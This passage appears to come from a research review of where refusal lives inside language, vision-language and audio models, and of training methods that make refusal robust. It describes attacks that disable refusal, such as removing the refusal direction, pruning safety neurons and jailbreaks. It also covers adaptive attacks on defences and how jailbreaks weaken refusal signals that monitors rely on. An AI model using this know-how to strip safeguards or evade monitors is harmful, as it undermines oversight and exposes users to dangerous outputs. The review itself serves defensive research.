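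The existing evidence suggests that information about harm sometimes reaches the heads without the model acting on it, and sometimes doesn't reach them. On MM-SafetyBench, Zheng and colleagues' detector could recognise harm from a model's heads even though the model went on to answer. Park and colleagues found little separation between harmful and harmless inputs in the same model when they used plain photographs and kept the question identical. Many MM-SafetyBench pictures contain a written caption, which may be easier for a language model to use than the shape of an object.

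*A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) raises a third possibility, that the presence of a picture pushes a model towards answering. It found that adding a harmless picture shifted activity along the same axis as the refusal direction derived from text in all 15 settings tested. In newer models, though, the effect on behaviour seems to be small or absent. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) tested ten models on harmful written requests with and without a harmless picture. The picture lowered the refusal rate in only two models, by less than two points each.

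### Neurons found with text alone

The same study contains the most direct test of transfer from text to images. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested ten models of 2 to 32 billion parameters, including recent ones such as Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-9B. Four were natively multimodal, meaning that their developers built them to process images from the start rather than adding vision to a finished language model.

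They first used probes to find neurons whose activity differed between refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones. They then set each candidate to its average value on harmless requests and kept it only if this reduced refusal clearly more than the same change did in 300 control neurons. To find backup neurons, they held the confirmed neurons at their harmless values and repeated the search twice. The first round found only 38 to 78 per cent of the final set, which shows that self-repair can hide many of the relevant neurons from a single search.

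The researchers used written requests to find between 48 and 130 neurons in each model. Disabling these neurons lowered refusal of harmful written requests by an average of 43 percentage points across conditions with different pictures or none. It also lowered refusal by about 20 points when the text was neutral and only the picture was harmful. In that case refusal fell in nine of the ten models. The exception, GLM-4.1V, had refused only 10.4 per cent of these requests before the neurons were disabled. Neurons found from text alone therefore help these models refuse harmful pictures.

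In the reverse search, which used harmful pictures with a neutral question, the researchers found no more than nine neurons in any model. They found only one in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Disabling it cut refusal by 40 points on pictures from the collection used to find it but had no effect on pictures from other sources. More than 80 per cent of the harmful pictures in the search came from one dataset, so the neuron may respond to some visual feature of that dataset.

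Li, Zhang and colleagues conclude that visual safety is spread out, whereas text safety is concentrated. Their neuron results support this, but their comparison of directions is weaker evidence than it appears. In Qwen2.5-VL, removing five text directions lowered refusal by 5 points and removing 100 lowered it by 7, so the effect levelled off early but was small throughout. Removing 50 visual directions lowered refusal by 53 points, but removing 50 random directions lowered it by 25.

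The role of the text neurons is also in some doubt. In some models, disabling them removed stock phrases such as "I cannot" far more often than it removed the refusal itself. The study provides little evidence about attention heads, because it measured attention only after the model had mixed the heads' outputs. Each head in LLaVA outputs 128 numbers, so a head could carry a visual signal too diffuse to show up in any single neuron.

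### Speech and video

Audio language models have the same basic design, with a speech encoder in place of the image encoder. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, had a synthetic voice read harmful requests to five such models. They measured the refusal margin, which is how much higher the model scores the opening words of a refusal ("Sorry") than those of an answer ("Sure").

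In Qwen2.5-Omni, removing the refusal direction from one layer just past the middle of the language model lowered the margin from 6.85 to −0.25. Removing the corresponding direction where speech enters the language model changed the margin by only 0.013. A direction derived from written requests had 99 per cent of the effect of one derived from speech, so the model seems to use almost entirely the same mechanism for both. Part of the 7.10 drop in the first test was due to wording, because the harmless prompts followed templates and the harmful ones did not. With naturally worded harmless prompts, the drop was 1.79.

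The same intervention turned 75 per cent of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers, 49 per cent of Voxtral's, 10 per cent of Ultravox's and none of DeSTA2.5's, although the margin fell by 5.6 to 7.7 in all four. The most likely reason is that Ultravox and DeSTA2.5 started with higher margins, which still favoured refusal after the drop. Foo and Lee mention this possibility but can't confirm it, because they measured the margins and the answers in separate runs.

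Speech is an easier case than a photograph because a recording of a request contains the same words as the written version, and the model may form something like an internal transcript. For pictures and video, *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) found that refusal directions derived from text transfer, but unevenly across models and layers. Its method also corrects for a general offset between text and other inputs, because without the correction the models refuse too many harmless requests.

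These audio and video results concern directions and layers, not individual heads. DeSTA2.5 would be a good model for testing heads because its developers kept the underlying Llama 3.1 model frozen, so its heads are the same as the text model's. Maskey and colleagues have already patched individual heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers could remove the same groups of heads from both models and compare how often each refuses written and spoken versions of the same request.

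## Is the attention head the right unit for describing safety?

Engineers split attention into heads so that a transformer could attend to several parts of a text at once. They did not design the split around behaviours such as refusal, so a behaviour may not fit it. Some of the findings that transferred best, to spoken requests and to models without attention, concerned directions rather than heads. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) warns that an analysis is doomed if researchers assume the wrong basic units. Heads seem useful for finding where a model moves information about a request, but poorly suited to describing that information.

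### What heads have going for them

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, which are the same for every team that studies the model, and nobody has to fit anything to find them. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of the units on which researchers intervene, counts this as a major attraction. Researchers can test every head in turn without a prior theory of how the model does the task. To find a direction, by contrast, they have to learn parameters that are not part of the model, and the result depends on their data and the fitting process.

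A developer can remove an attention head exactly, because the layer's output is a sum with a separate term for each head. The developer can also freeze or retrain only the weights that belong to that head. A direction has no weights of its own, because many components write along it.

Those who favour the head as the unit can also point to past successes. *HydraHead* (2026) describes heads as meaningful functional units and cites studies that found heads specialising in position, syntax or rare words. One of those studies pruned most of the other heads with negligible loss of quality.

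The best argument for using heads as the unit is that, in a standard transformer, only heads move information between token positions. Even if directions are the right description of what the model represents, an account of refusal still has to explain how information about the harmful part of a request reached the position where the answer begins.

### One head, several jobs

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to work out what every head in GPT-2 small does. For each layer, they joined the outputs of all 12 heads into one long vector and trained a sparse autoencoder on it. Each feature it learned is a direction in this joint space, so they could cut the direction $d_i$ into 12 slices, one per head. The length of a slice shows roughly how much that head contributes to the feature:

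$$\text{share}_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_{j}\lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}$$

For each of the 144 heads, the researchers read examples of the ten features with the largest shares and asked whether these had anything in common. They estimate that at least 90 per cent of the heads have several unrelated roles, which leaves at most 14 with a single role. They confirmed one case by disabling the head, which made the model worse at both repeating a number from earlier in the text and completing web links, much more than disabling other heads in the same layer did.

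The estimate depends on human judgement and could be wrong in either direction. A head that seems to have a single function after ten of its features are examined may have an unrelated eleventh. A head that promotes words related to the text's topic, whatever it is, could be counted as having one function or hundreds. The heads that matter for refusal in Llama 2 may well be like this second example. If they carry the subject of a request to the start of the answer, they do so for recipes as well as for explosives, and "safety head" describes only the part of their function that safety researchers tested.

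Researchers can also look for separate functions inside a single head. *Beyond Components* (2025) broke down the weight matrices of heads and found independent directions with distinct functions. In one head, these included separating meanings, tracking which entity is prominent and handling the start of a sequence. Removing that head would disrupt all three. This matters for safety because some heads in Gemma-3 are linked to both sycophancy and truthfulness, and steering them along one direction affected one behaviour and left the other almost unchanged.

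### One job, several heads

A concept can also lie across two components so that neither reveals it. Let $h$ be 1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one. Let $t$ measure something unrelated, such as how technical the wording is, and suppose that it varies much more, following a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. Two invented components output

$$a = h + t, \qquad b = h - t$$

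The value of $a$ depends mostly on $t$, so guessing "harmful" whenever $a$ is positive is right only 58 per cent of the time, little better than chance. The same is true of $b$. But $a + b = 2h$, so guessing "harmful" whenever the sum is positive is right every time. If we plot $a$ against $b$, harmfulness lies along the diagonal rather than along either component's axis.

Now suppose a later layer refuses whenever the sum is positive. The intact model refuses every harmful request and no harmless ones. If either component is set to zero, the model refuses only 58 per cent of harmful requests and also refuses 42 per cent of harmless ones. An experimenter who saw this result would conclude that both are safety components. Refusal does depend on both, but each mainly carries information about technical wording.

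Researchers use the term "attention superposition" for the real version of this. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) raises the question of whether heads are the correct unit of study, but offers only a theoretical example, in which two heads perform three tasks. It also reports that the researchers who first suggested the idea came to doubt their own toy example. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) provides a clearer case, using small attention models trained to solve several regression problems at once. When there were enough heads, a separate pair handled each problem. With three heads for two problems, all three worked on both, and one played opposite roles in the two problems.

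*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) offers preliminary evidence from another small model. The model's heads never attended perfectly to the correct token, so the researchers sharpened one head's attention while leaving the others active. Overall performance often got worse, which suggests that the heads had adjusted to one another's imperfections.

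For a real language model, the best figures come from He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. They trained a replacement for each attention layer of Pythia-160M, made of thousands of narrow heads that each write along a single direction. Then they counted how many of the original heads it takes to account for 90 per cent of what a narrow head writes. One was enough for about half of them. A quarter needed two, an eighth needed three, and the last eighth needed more. (The main text of the paper says that only about 25 per cent of the narrow heads are spread over several original ones. That matches the share needing three or more, so the two passages may be using different cut-offs.)

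Half of the narrow heads did come from a single original head, so these counts don't weigh against heads in every case. The counts also depend on the replacement, which is itself a fitted dictionary. He and colleagues also trained a replacement for Llama-3.1-8B and used it to study arithmetic and long-range topics. Nobody seems to have used it to check whether the heads that matter for refusal come from a single original head or are spread across several.

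### What the alternatives cost

Unlike heads and neurons, none of the alternatives comes as a fixed list. The table shows how many candidates of each kind a researcher has to consider in Llama-3.1-8B.

| Unit | Number of candidates | How researchers find them |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head | 1,024 | The architecture lists them |
| MLP neuron | About 459,000 | The architecture lists them |
| Direction | Infinitely many | Compare two sets of prompts, or train a probe |
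| Feature | As many as the researcher chooses, often tens of thousands per layer | Train a sparse autoencoder |
| Circuit made of heads | $2^{1024}$ subsets, before counting connections | Search, usually one step at a time |

### Directions

The most successful alternative to the attention head is Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction. In each of 13 chat models, removing one direction from the model's activations suppressed refusals, and adding it produced them. No single head has matched this. Later work has mostly revised the claim that refusal depends on only one direction.

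Any two of the 11 refusal directions in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. This sounds like moderate agreement, but it is hard to interpret. Ten of the 11 directions have the form $m_k - m_0$, where $m_k$ is the average activity for one kind of refusal and $m_0$ is the average for the same pool of harmless prompts. Suppose that all these averages lay at the same distance $s$ from a common centre, in completely unrelated directions. Two of the differences would still have a similarity of

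$$\frac{(m_1-m_0)\cdot(m_2-m_0)}{\lVert m_1-m_0\rVert\,\lVert m_2-m_0\rVert} = \frac{s^2}{2s^2} = 0.5$$

because they share $m_0$. The reported similarities are therefore about what a shared baseline would produce on its own. It could also help to explain why steering along any of the directions has much the same effect, since each of them pushes the model away from the state in which it answers harmless questions.

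When researchers removed a direction derived from safety refusals, the model's safety refusals fell sharply. But it still refused roughly 30 to 50 per cent of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable, beyond its abilities or that treated it as human. Removing a direction derived from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal reduced refusals broadly. So a refusal direction covers more or less the kinds of refusal it was derived from, and a developer who derived one from bomb-making requests would learn less about other kinds than the word "refusal" suggests.

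Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) describe refusal in terms of "concept cones". A cone contains every positive mixture of several basic directions, so many directions can control refusal. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as evidence that refusal has a complex spatial structure. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately. According to *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, their results suggest that harm-related directions may already be present in earlier layers and at the last token of the user's request, before the position where the model commits to an answer. Extracting a direction at that later position would miss them.

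Barez and colleagues conclude more generally that a direction can steer refusal without being its only representation or a complete one. Other, unidentified structures may matter just as much.

A refusal direction may also have more to do with tone than with danger. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features to break down the direction that separates a small model's refusals from its wrong answers. It found style features, including apology, polite phrasing, officialese and the first person. Only one of them produces the refusal's opening word, and that feature accounts for the causal effect.

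### Features

Prakash and colleagues looked for the features behind refusal in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 861 harmful requests, they searched for a set of features whose removal would make the model comply. Across all the requests, they found 110 different features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma. Removing them made Llama answer 70 per cent of the requests and Gemma 33 per cent. Removing the same number of randomly chosen active features reversed no refusals in Llama and only five in Gemma, so the effect is specific to the selected features.

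However, most of the selected features were inactive on the requests for which they seemed critical. When Prakash and colleagues removed only the active features, successes fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. They conclude that the inactive features switch on when others are removed. If so, self-repair is a problem for descriptions based on features as well as those based on attention heads.

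In Llama, 74 per cent of the dormant features became active, but about 97 per cent of those did so at the first token, a marker that opens every text. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activity at the first token cannot depend on the request that follows. These features therefore can't be backup detectors of harm. Many heads attend to the first token by default, and the removal may have disturbed a position on which much of the network relies. Some of the dormant features are connected with refusal, however, because amplifying them at the first token made Gemma warn that meditation was potentially harmful.

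The feature labels were even less reliable. Three annotators read an automatic description of each feature and the texts that activated it most, then chose the kinds of harm it represented. Their majority verdict matched the kinds of harm that activated the feature only 13 per cent of the time. Agreement was harder because a feature could belong to several kinds, but 13 per cent is much too low for anyone to audit a model by reading the labels. Most features had descriptions about programming and punctuation.

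Features also have a generalisation problem that heads do not, because two analyses of the same model can find different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), cited by Prakash and colleagues, found that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points share only about 30 per cent of their features. Hu and colleagues see this as a problem in principle, since a model's activity can be broken down into features in more than one way, so the data do not determine which features are the mechanism.

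Features can also be harder to test in practice. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* tested directions in three models but features in only two, because no public autoencoder existed for the third. Joshi and colleagues also list four things that researchers call features (single neurons, directions, elements of a learned dictionary and nodes in a circuit), so two papers that each report "refusal features" may not be describing the same kind of object.

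### Circuits

Researchers who describe a model's behaviour with a circuit still have to choose the circuit's nodes, which may be attention heads or other components. Barez and colleagues distinguish two traditions. In the older one, researchers collect a dataset that tests some ability and search for the smallest set of heads and MLP layers that preserves the model's performance on it. In the newer one, they take a single prompt and trace how features influence one another until the model produces its answer.

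Each tradition has its own difficulty with transfer. The first judges a circuit by how well it recovers performance on a chosen dataset, so the circuit may not cover requests unlike those in the dataset. The second explains one prompt at a time, so even a definitive explanation concerns only that prompt. Prakash and colleagues mention one such attempt, in which Lindsey and colleagues traced a refusal under a single jailbreak prompt in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* and did not reach a definitive explanation.

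A circuit is a partial explanation, so it can also leave out the pathway that an attacker will use. Nobody can check every possible circuit, and even searches over coarse blocks quickly become too large. Circuit tracing also has the problem that features can be spread across heads. He et al. point out that when several heads compute a feature together, any one head's attention pattern does not explain the mechanism and may be misleading.

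### Rivals or levels of description?

Heads and directions do not have to compete, because the residual stream is a sum. If $r$ is a refusal direction of length one, the model's activity along it after layer $\ell$ is

$$r\cdot h_\ell = r\cdot h_0 + \sum_{\text{heads } i} r\cdot o_i + \sum_{\text{MLPs } k} r\cdot m_k$$

where $h_0$ is the vector for the token itself, and $o_i$ and $m_k$ are what the heads and MLP layers up to that point have added. Every head has a definite share of the refusal signal, which may be negative.

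Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, used this fact to ask which parts of four open models build the refusal direction. They studied whole attention and MLP blocks. Each model has 26 to 38 of these blocks before the point where the direction works best. Removing the direction from the output of 10 to 13 of them had 88 to 101 per cent of the effect of removing it from the stream. The attention blocks provided most of the signal that separates harmful from harmless requests. The MLP blocks' contributions were more diffuse, and some worked against refusal.

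Siu and colleagues conclude that the model does not encode refusal diffusely. This is fair for two of the models, where removing the direction from all the unselected blocks had almost no effect. In Qwen3-4B, the same intervention produced an attack success rate of 34.6 per cent, which suggests considerable redundancy. The selected blocks also make up 28 to 48 per cent of all components, counting the initial token vectors as one component, so calling them sparse is generous. And because an attention block contains every head in its layer, the result doesn't show how many heads are involved. Even without splitting these blocks into heads, there were up to $2^{39}$ (about 550 billion) possible sets of components, too many to search exhaustively, so the researchers removed blocks from the set one at a time.

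They also argue that the refusal direction is concentrated in about half of the residual stream's coordinates, which would make individual coordinates a meaningful unit. But the direction is hardly more concentrated than a random one by this measure, since 51 to 54 per cent of the coordinates cover 95 per cent of its squared length, compared with about 55 per cent for a direction with random, normally distributed coordinates. Rotating the refusal direction at random did abolish its effect, but a random direction should have little influence on refusal whether or not individual coordinates are meaningful.

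The best evidence that the units describe one mechanism comes from comparing studies of the same model. Refusal looks diffuse in Gemma-2-2B whichever unit researchers choose. When Frank removed whole groups of heads, 29 of 30 refusals remained. Siu and colleagues needed a larger share of its components (48 per cent) than in any of their other models. Prakash and colleagues needed 23 times as many features as in Llama, for less than half the effect. Each comparison has flaws, and the feature counts in particular come from different dictionaries and searches. But if heads, blocks and features were unrelated ways of dividing a network, we would have no reason to expect the results to agree. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* similarly describes directions and features as different levels of the same phenomenon, with a shared core of features and a long tail that determines the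 style of the refusal.

Llama-2-7b-chat would allow a direct test, since flattening the attention of one head there breaks refusal. Flattening changes the head's output by some vector $\delta$, which splits into a part along the refusal direction and everything else:

$$\delta = (r\cdot\delta)\,r + \delta_\perp$$

Researchers could flatten the head and then undo only the part of the change that lies along $r$. If refusals return, the head and the direction are two descriptions of one mechanism, and the head matters because of what it writes along $r$. If refusals return only when researchers undo the rest of the change, the head contributes something that the direction misses. Zhao and colleagues' work suggests that this could be information about harm, which later layers turn into a refusal. Researchers could check this by repeating the test with a harmfulness direction in place of $r$.

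Adding enough of the refusal direction makes a model refuse anything, so the researchers should restore exactly the amount that was lost and confirm that the model still answers harmless requests. They would also need to make an equally large change along a random direction for comparison. To run the test with features, they should use at least two dictionaries trained from different random starting points. A result that held for only one dictionary would be better evidence about the dictionaries than about how Llama 2 refuses.

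## Can training or monitoring based on components make models safer?

If refusal depends on a few components, a developer might preserve it by protecting those components during later training or monitoring them while the model runs. Trying this also tests the finding, because correctly locating a behaviour should help developers preserve or change it. So far, protecting located components has worked poorly, while training models not to depend on them has worked better, at least against attacks that remove neurons.

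### Editing facts where they aren't stored

Researchers who edit facts in language models used to assume that the best place to edit a fact is where the model stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model. They located each fact with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. It adds noise to the subject's name to make the correct answer less probable, then restores the original activity in a few neighbouring layers. The more the answer's probability recovers, the more information about the fact those layers carry.

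They then used ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by changing one MLP layer, on different layers in turn. They scored each edit by how much of the possible gain in the new answer's probability it achieved:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}}-p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}}$$

Edits to the layer that ROME normally changes were slightly less successful for facts that tracing linked more strongly to that layer (a correlation of −0.13). Across layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

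ROME scored above 96 per cent on average in every tested layer except the last, so most of that variation was presumably between the last layer and the rest, which left little for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tested three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact. In those tests, the choice of layer explained much less of the variation, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

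Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information the model gathers in other layers. They still think tracing shows where a model carries a fact, but they treat where to intervene as a separate question. Their evidence comes from short factual prompts and two older models.

### Control from many places

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar problem with attention heads. They used Alpaca-7B, an early chat model with 1,024 heads, and chose the 16 heads where probes best distinguished true answers from false ones. Applying a standard steering method to these heads made the model more truthful, while applying it to 16 random heads usually had no noticeable effect. This looks like good evidence that the 16 chosen heads carry truthfulness.

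However, the steering method calculates its edit from the same activity that the probes use, so it is at a disadvantage in any head where the probes do badly. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. With these edits, random sets often worked as well as the located set, and about as well as editing all the heads. They also edited 24 random heads one at a time. Five were just as effective, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

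A trained edit can add something new to the network, so it shows where truthfulness can be controlled without showing where the model computes it. The result doesn't undermine removal experiments, because they test what the model already depends on. But it casts doubt on the evidence for the sycophancy heads, which Genadi and colleagues chose by probing and tested by steering.

Researchers who try to make models forget dangerous or private knowledge face the same difficulty. *LACUNA* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Lee and colleagues that, like Hase's, found no causal link between targeting the located weights and successfully removing the knowledge. It also points out that checking one locating method against another is circular, since both could be wrong. LACUNA avoids this by setting where a model will store certain knowledge before training the model on it. Researchers could test methods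 for finding safety components in the same way, using a model trained to keep refusal in known weights.

Targeting specific components may still help if researchers choose the right stage of the computation. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) proposes editing the MLP layers that look up a fact, because an attacker might find another way to extract a fact that is still in the residual stream. How a model organises its knowledge also matters. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) tested the same three unlearning algorithms on the same data, varying only the model. Unlearning did less damage to the knowledge a model was supposed to keep when that knowledge shared less structure with the knowledge to be forgotten.

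### Freezing the located weights

Fine-tuning a chat model on new data can weaken its refusals, even if nobody intends this. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) tested whether locating the weights that matter for refusal and freezing them would prevent this. Removing these weights broke refusal, so the model did depend on them, but cheap fine-tuning attacks still worked when they were frozen.

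Freezing a component fixes its weights, but training can still change its input. Suppose a neuron multiplies its input by 2, and the model refuses if the result is above 1. A harmful request gives the neuron an input of 1, so the result is 2 and the model refuses. If fine-tuning changes an earlier layer so that the input falls to 0.4, the result is 0.8 and the model complies, even though the neuron hasn't changed. Training can also change later layers so that the neuron's output no longer affects whether the model refuses. Freezing would have to block every way that training could change the outcome, and Wang and Veitch's experiment suggests that there are many.

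SafeNeuron, a training method from 2026, uses freezing for a different purpose. It freezes the located neurons during further safety training so that the model has to build additional routes to refusal in the remaining weights (Gao, Quan and colleagues, *NeuronGuard*, 2026). A method for locating safety regions has the same name but scores neurons differently.

SafeNeuron helps against attacks that remove neurons, but how much it helps varies between models. In *No Single Neuron of Failure*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested several protected models by removing about 3,700 neurons chosen separately for each model. SafeNeuron reduced harmful answers from 270 to 56 out of 313 in the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, but only from 279 to 183 in the 7-billion-parameter version.

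### Training with half the heads missing

Another strategy is to damage the model on purpose while it learns to refuse. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* does this with heads. At every training step on a harmful request, it drops each head with a probability of one half and doubles the output of the others to keep the average the same. It leaves all heads in place for harmless requests. The model minimises

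$$0.2\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[-\log p_{\text{drop}}(y\mid x)\big] + 0.8\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\big[-\log p(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $y$ is the answer the original model gave to request $x$. No head can count on any other being there, so the model does best if many of them can support a refusal.

The researchers trained four chat models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters in this way. When they removed the heads that contributed most to the refusal direction, harmful answers increased much more gradually than before training. That test resembles the training, but the researchers also used jailbreaks, which leave the network intact. Before training, four kinds of jailbreak produced harmful answers 38 to 100 per cent of the time. After training, the rate was at most 2 per cent in three of the models. In Qwen2, the fourth, it was 21 per cent for one jailbreak and 8 per cent for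 another.

The models lost little ordinary ability, and the largest fall across seven standard tests was 2.5 points. On a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the refusal rate rose from 79 to 81 per cent in Llama 2 and stayed the same or fell slightly in the other models.

These comparisons all use as their baseline the original models, which had not received the extra refusal training. Some of the benefit could therefore come from that training itself, whether or not any heads were missing.

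### Masking 8,000 neurons

Xie and colleagues apply the same idea to MLP neurons, and they include a control for the extra training. They first estimate how much removing each neuron would make a refusal less likely, and switch off the 8,000 neurons with the highest scores for the whole of the training. They also drop 15 per cent of the remaining neurons at random at each step. Under this damage, the model learns from refusals of harmful requests and from good answers to harmless ones:

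$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}}$$

All neurons are active again in the finished model. The fixed mask forces the model to refuse without its usual neurons, and the random dropping discourages it from relying on a new small group. To see why, let neuron $j$ contribute $c_j$ to a refusal score. Dropping neurons with probability $p$, and scaling up the rest, leaves the average score unchanged but gives it a variance of

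$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j c_j^2$$

If one neuron contributes 10, the sum of squared contributions is 100, and with $p = 0.15$ the score has a standard deviation of about 4.2. If 100 neurons contribute 0.1 each, the total contribution is still 10, but the sum of squares is 1 and the standard deviation is only about 0.42. Training favours the second arrangement because a score that varies less is less likely to fall low enough for the model to comply.

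The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The middle columns show the number of harmful answers to 313 harmful requests. SN-Tune is an earlier method that locates safety neurons and tunes them.

| Model | Intact | Severest pruning test | Wanda pruning | Refusal direction removed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 | 279 | 87 | 299 | 4.0% |
| SN-Tune | 16 | 273 | 121 | 296 | 36.8% |
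| Standard safety training | 0 | 245 | 64 | 295 | 5.2% |
| SafeNeuron | 0 | 183 | 49 | 295 | 7.6% |
| Masking and dropping | 0 | 9 | 4 | 289 | 4.8% |

Masking and dropping clearly gave the best protection against pruning. Over-refusal hardly changed, and scores on science questions and school mathematics rose. In a separate check, the pruned model still answered every harmless request, so it wasn't just refusing everything. This check matters because when Xie and colleagues masked only 1,000 neurons in training, the model gave no harmful answers in the most severe pruning test but answered just 32.5 per cent of harmless requests.

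Under the most severe pruning, the plain fine-tuning control achieved roughly 90 per cent or more of the reduction from 279 harmful answers to 9, so the masking seems to have added little. The control and the variants with only the mask or only the random dropping gave between 21 and 38 harmful answers. The difference between 9 and 21 is small enough that a second training run could change it.

Xie and colleagues also tested attacks that were not used to design the method, including pruning by Wanda scores, which the trained model resisted well. However, they justify masking 8,000 neurons partly by the results of these tests, so the tests were not fully independent. Masking other numbers of neurons, from 3,000 to 20,000, gave at most 31 harmful answers, so the lack of full independence probably makes little difference to the conclusion.

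The method failed to protect this model against removal of the refusal direction, with 289 of 313 answers harmful. We would expect this if the training spread refusal over many neurons that all still write along the same direction, because removing that direction cancels all their contributions at once. But in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, harmful answers under the same attack fell from 133 to 17, so the training may have changed more there than which neurons write the signal. Spreading refusal over components therefore doesn't guarantee that it becomes more complex in any other way.

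Protection against unsafe images was similarly uneven. The pruned Qwen2.5-VL gave 10 harmful answers to them, down from 169. The pruned LLaVA-1.5 gave 231, down only from 243, and it still gave 182 without pruning. LLaVA-1.5 did well when the harmful instruction was written inside the image, giving 20 harmful answers after pruning.

### Updating the map during training

The mask in Xie and colleagues' method stays the same throughout training. Gao and colleagues instead look for the neurons again as the model changes. Their method, NeuronGuard, protects a model while a developer fine-tunes it for some other task. Every 200 steps, it trains a probe in each layer to recognise harmful requests, and selects the 5 per cent of neurons with the largest positive weights in the probe. The model then minimises

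$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}}^{\text{ablated}} + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{ablated}}\,\|\,p\big)$$

The second term rewards refusals with the selected neurons present, and the third rewards them with those neurons absent. The last term keeps the model's predictions similar in both cases. If the weight updates for learning the task and learning to refuse conflict, the method picks one of the two at random and removes the part that opposes the other.

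In Llama-3.1-8B, NeuronGuard cut the success rate of an attack that removes safety neurons from 89 per cent to 4 per cent. The success rates of five kinds of jailbreak fell from between 15 and 35 per cent to 1 per cent or less. Gao and colleagues also tested attackers who know how the defence works. One repeated the search for safety neurons five times, removing those it found each time, and succeeded in 9 per cent of attempts. Another used nonlinear probes to find neurons that NeuronGuard's linear probes might miss, and succeeded in 5 per cent.

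Accuracy on the fine-tuning tasks usually fell by a few points at most, although Qwen2.5 dropped from 65 to 58 per cent on school mathematics. Gao and colleagues did not test over-refusal. The fine-tuning tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, would not show whether a model had started to refuse harmless questions about medicines or knives. This gap is serious because the refusal terms use only harmful requests.

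Gao and colleagues also prove that their method lowers an upper limit on the attack success rate. But the proof assumes the selected neurons are switched off during the attack, whereas the finished model uses them normally, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

After plain refusal training, the pruning attack succeeded 71 per cent of the time in Gao and colleagues' experiment, but at most 12 per cent of the time in Xie and colleagues'. Gao and colleagues trained a small set of added weights alongside another task, while Xie and colleagues retrained all the MLP layers, which could explain the difference. Ablating neurons was not enough by itself for Gao and colleagues either. Without the term that keeps the predictions similar, the attack's success rate was 78 per cent, so the benefit came from combining the two.

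### Watching the heads

A monitor can use any component that carries useful information, even if that component doesn't control the behaviour. Zheng and colleagues built a detector from the outputs of safety heads, and it recognised harmful requests that the model would have answered. Wang and Veitch caution that locating knowledge in certain heads doesn't provide a way to monitor behaviour, because changes in unrelated parts of the model can alter what it does. This objection largely doesn't apply to a detector that only classifies requests, since such a detector doesn't predict the model's answer.

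Monitors are also better designed to detect harm than refusal, because the internal sign of harm sometimes survives a jailbreak that suppresses the refusal. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* measured how strongly the top eight heads in Llama 2 write along the refusal direction. Their combined score was consistently lower for jailbreak prompts than for the same requests asked plainly, so a monitor that relied on a strong refusal signal would tend to miss successful jailbreaks.

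### Concentration depends on training

Xie and colleagues removed neurons from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, at each step choosing those that then mattered most for refusal. The original model reached a preset level of damage after losing 183 neurons, while a version trained with masking reached it after losing 8,004. Both have the same architecture, so the difference comes from training.

Part of the increase could come from refusal becoming stronger rather than more spread out. Suppose a model refuses when its neurons contribute more than 5.5 in total, and ten neurons contribute 1 each. Removing five of them stops the refusal. If training doubles every contribution, stopping it requires removing eight, although refusal is still spread evenly over the same ten neurons. A 44-fold increase looks too large to be explained by this alone, and the search found new neurons in different layers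 after each round of removal. Running the same test on the model fine-tuned without masking would show how much the masking added.

Training that strengthens the safety neurons found by a search can also make a model more fragile. In the most severe pruning test, the original Gemma-7B gave only 62 harmful answers, far fewer than most of the other models, but it gave 211 after SN-Tune had adjusted its safety neurons. SN-Tune had little effect on the Qwen and Llama models in this test, so the result may be specific to Gemma.

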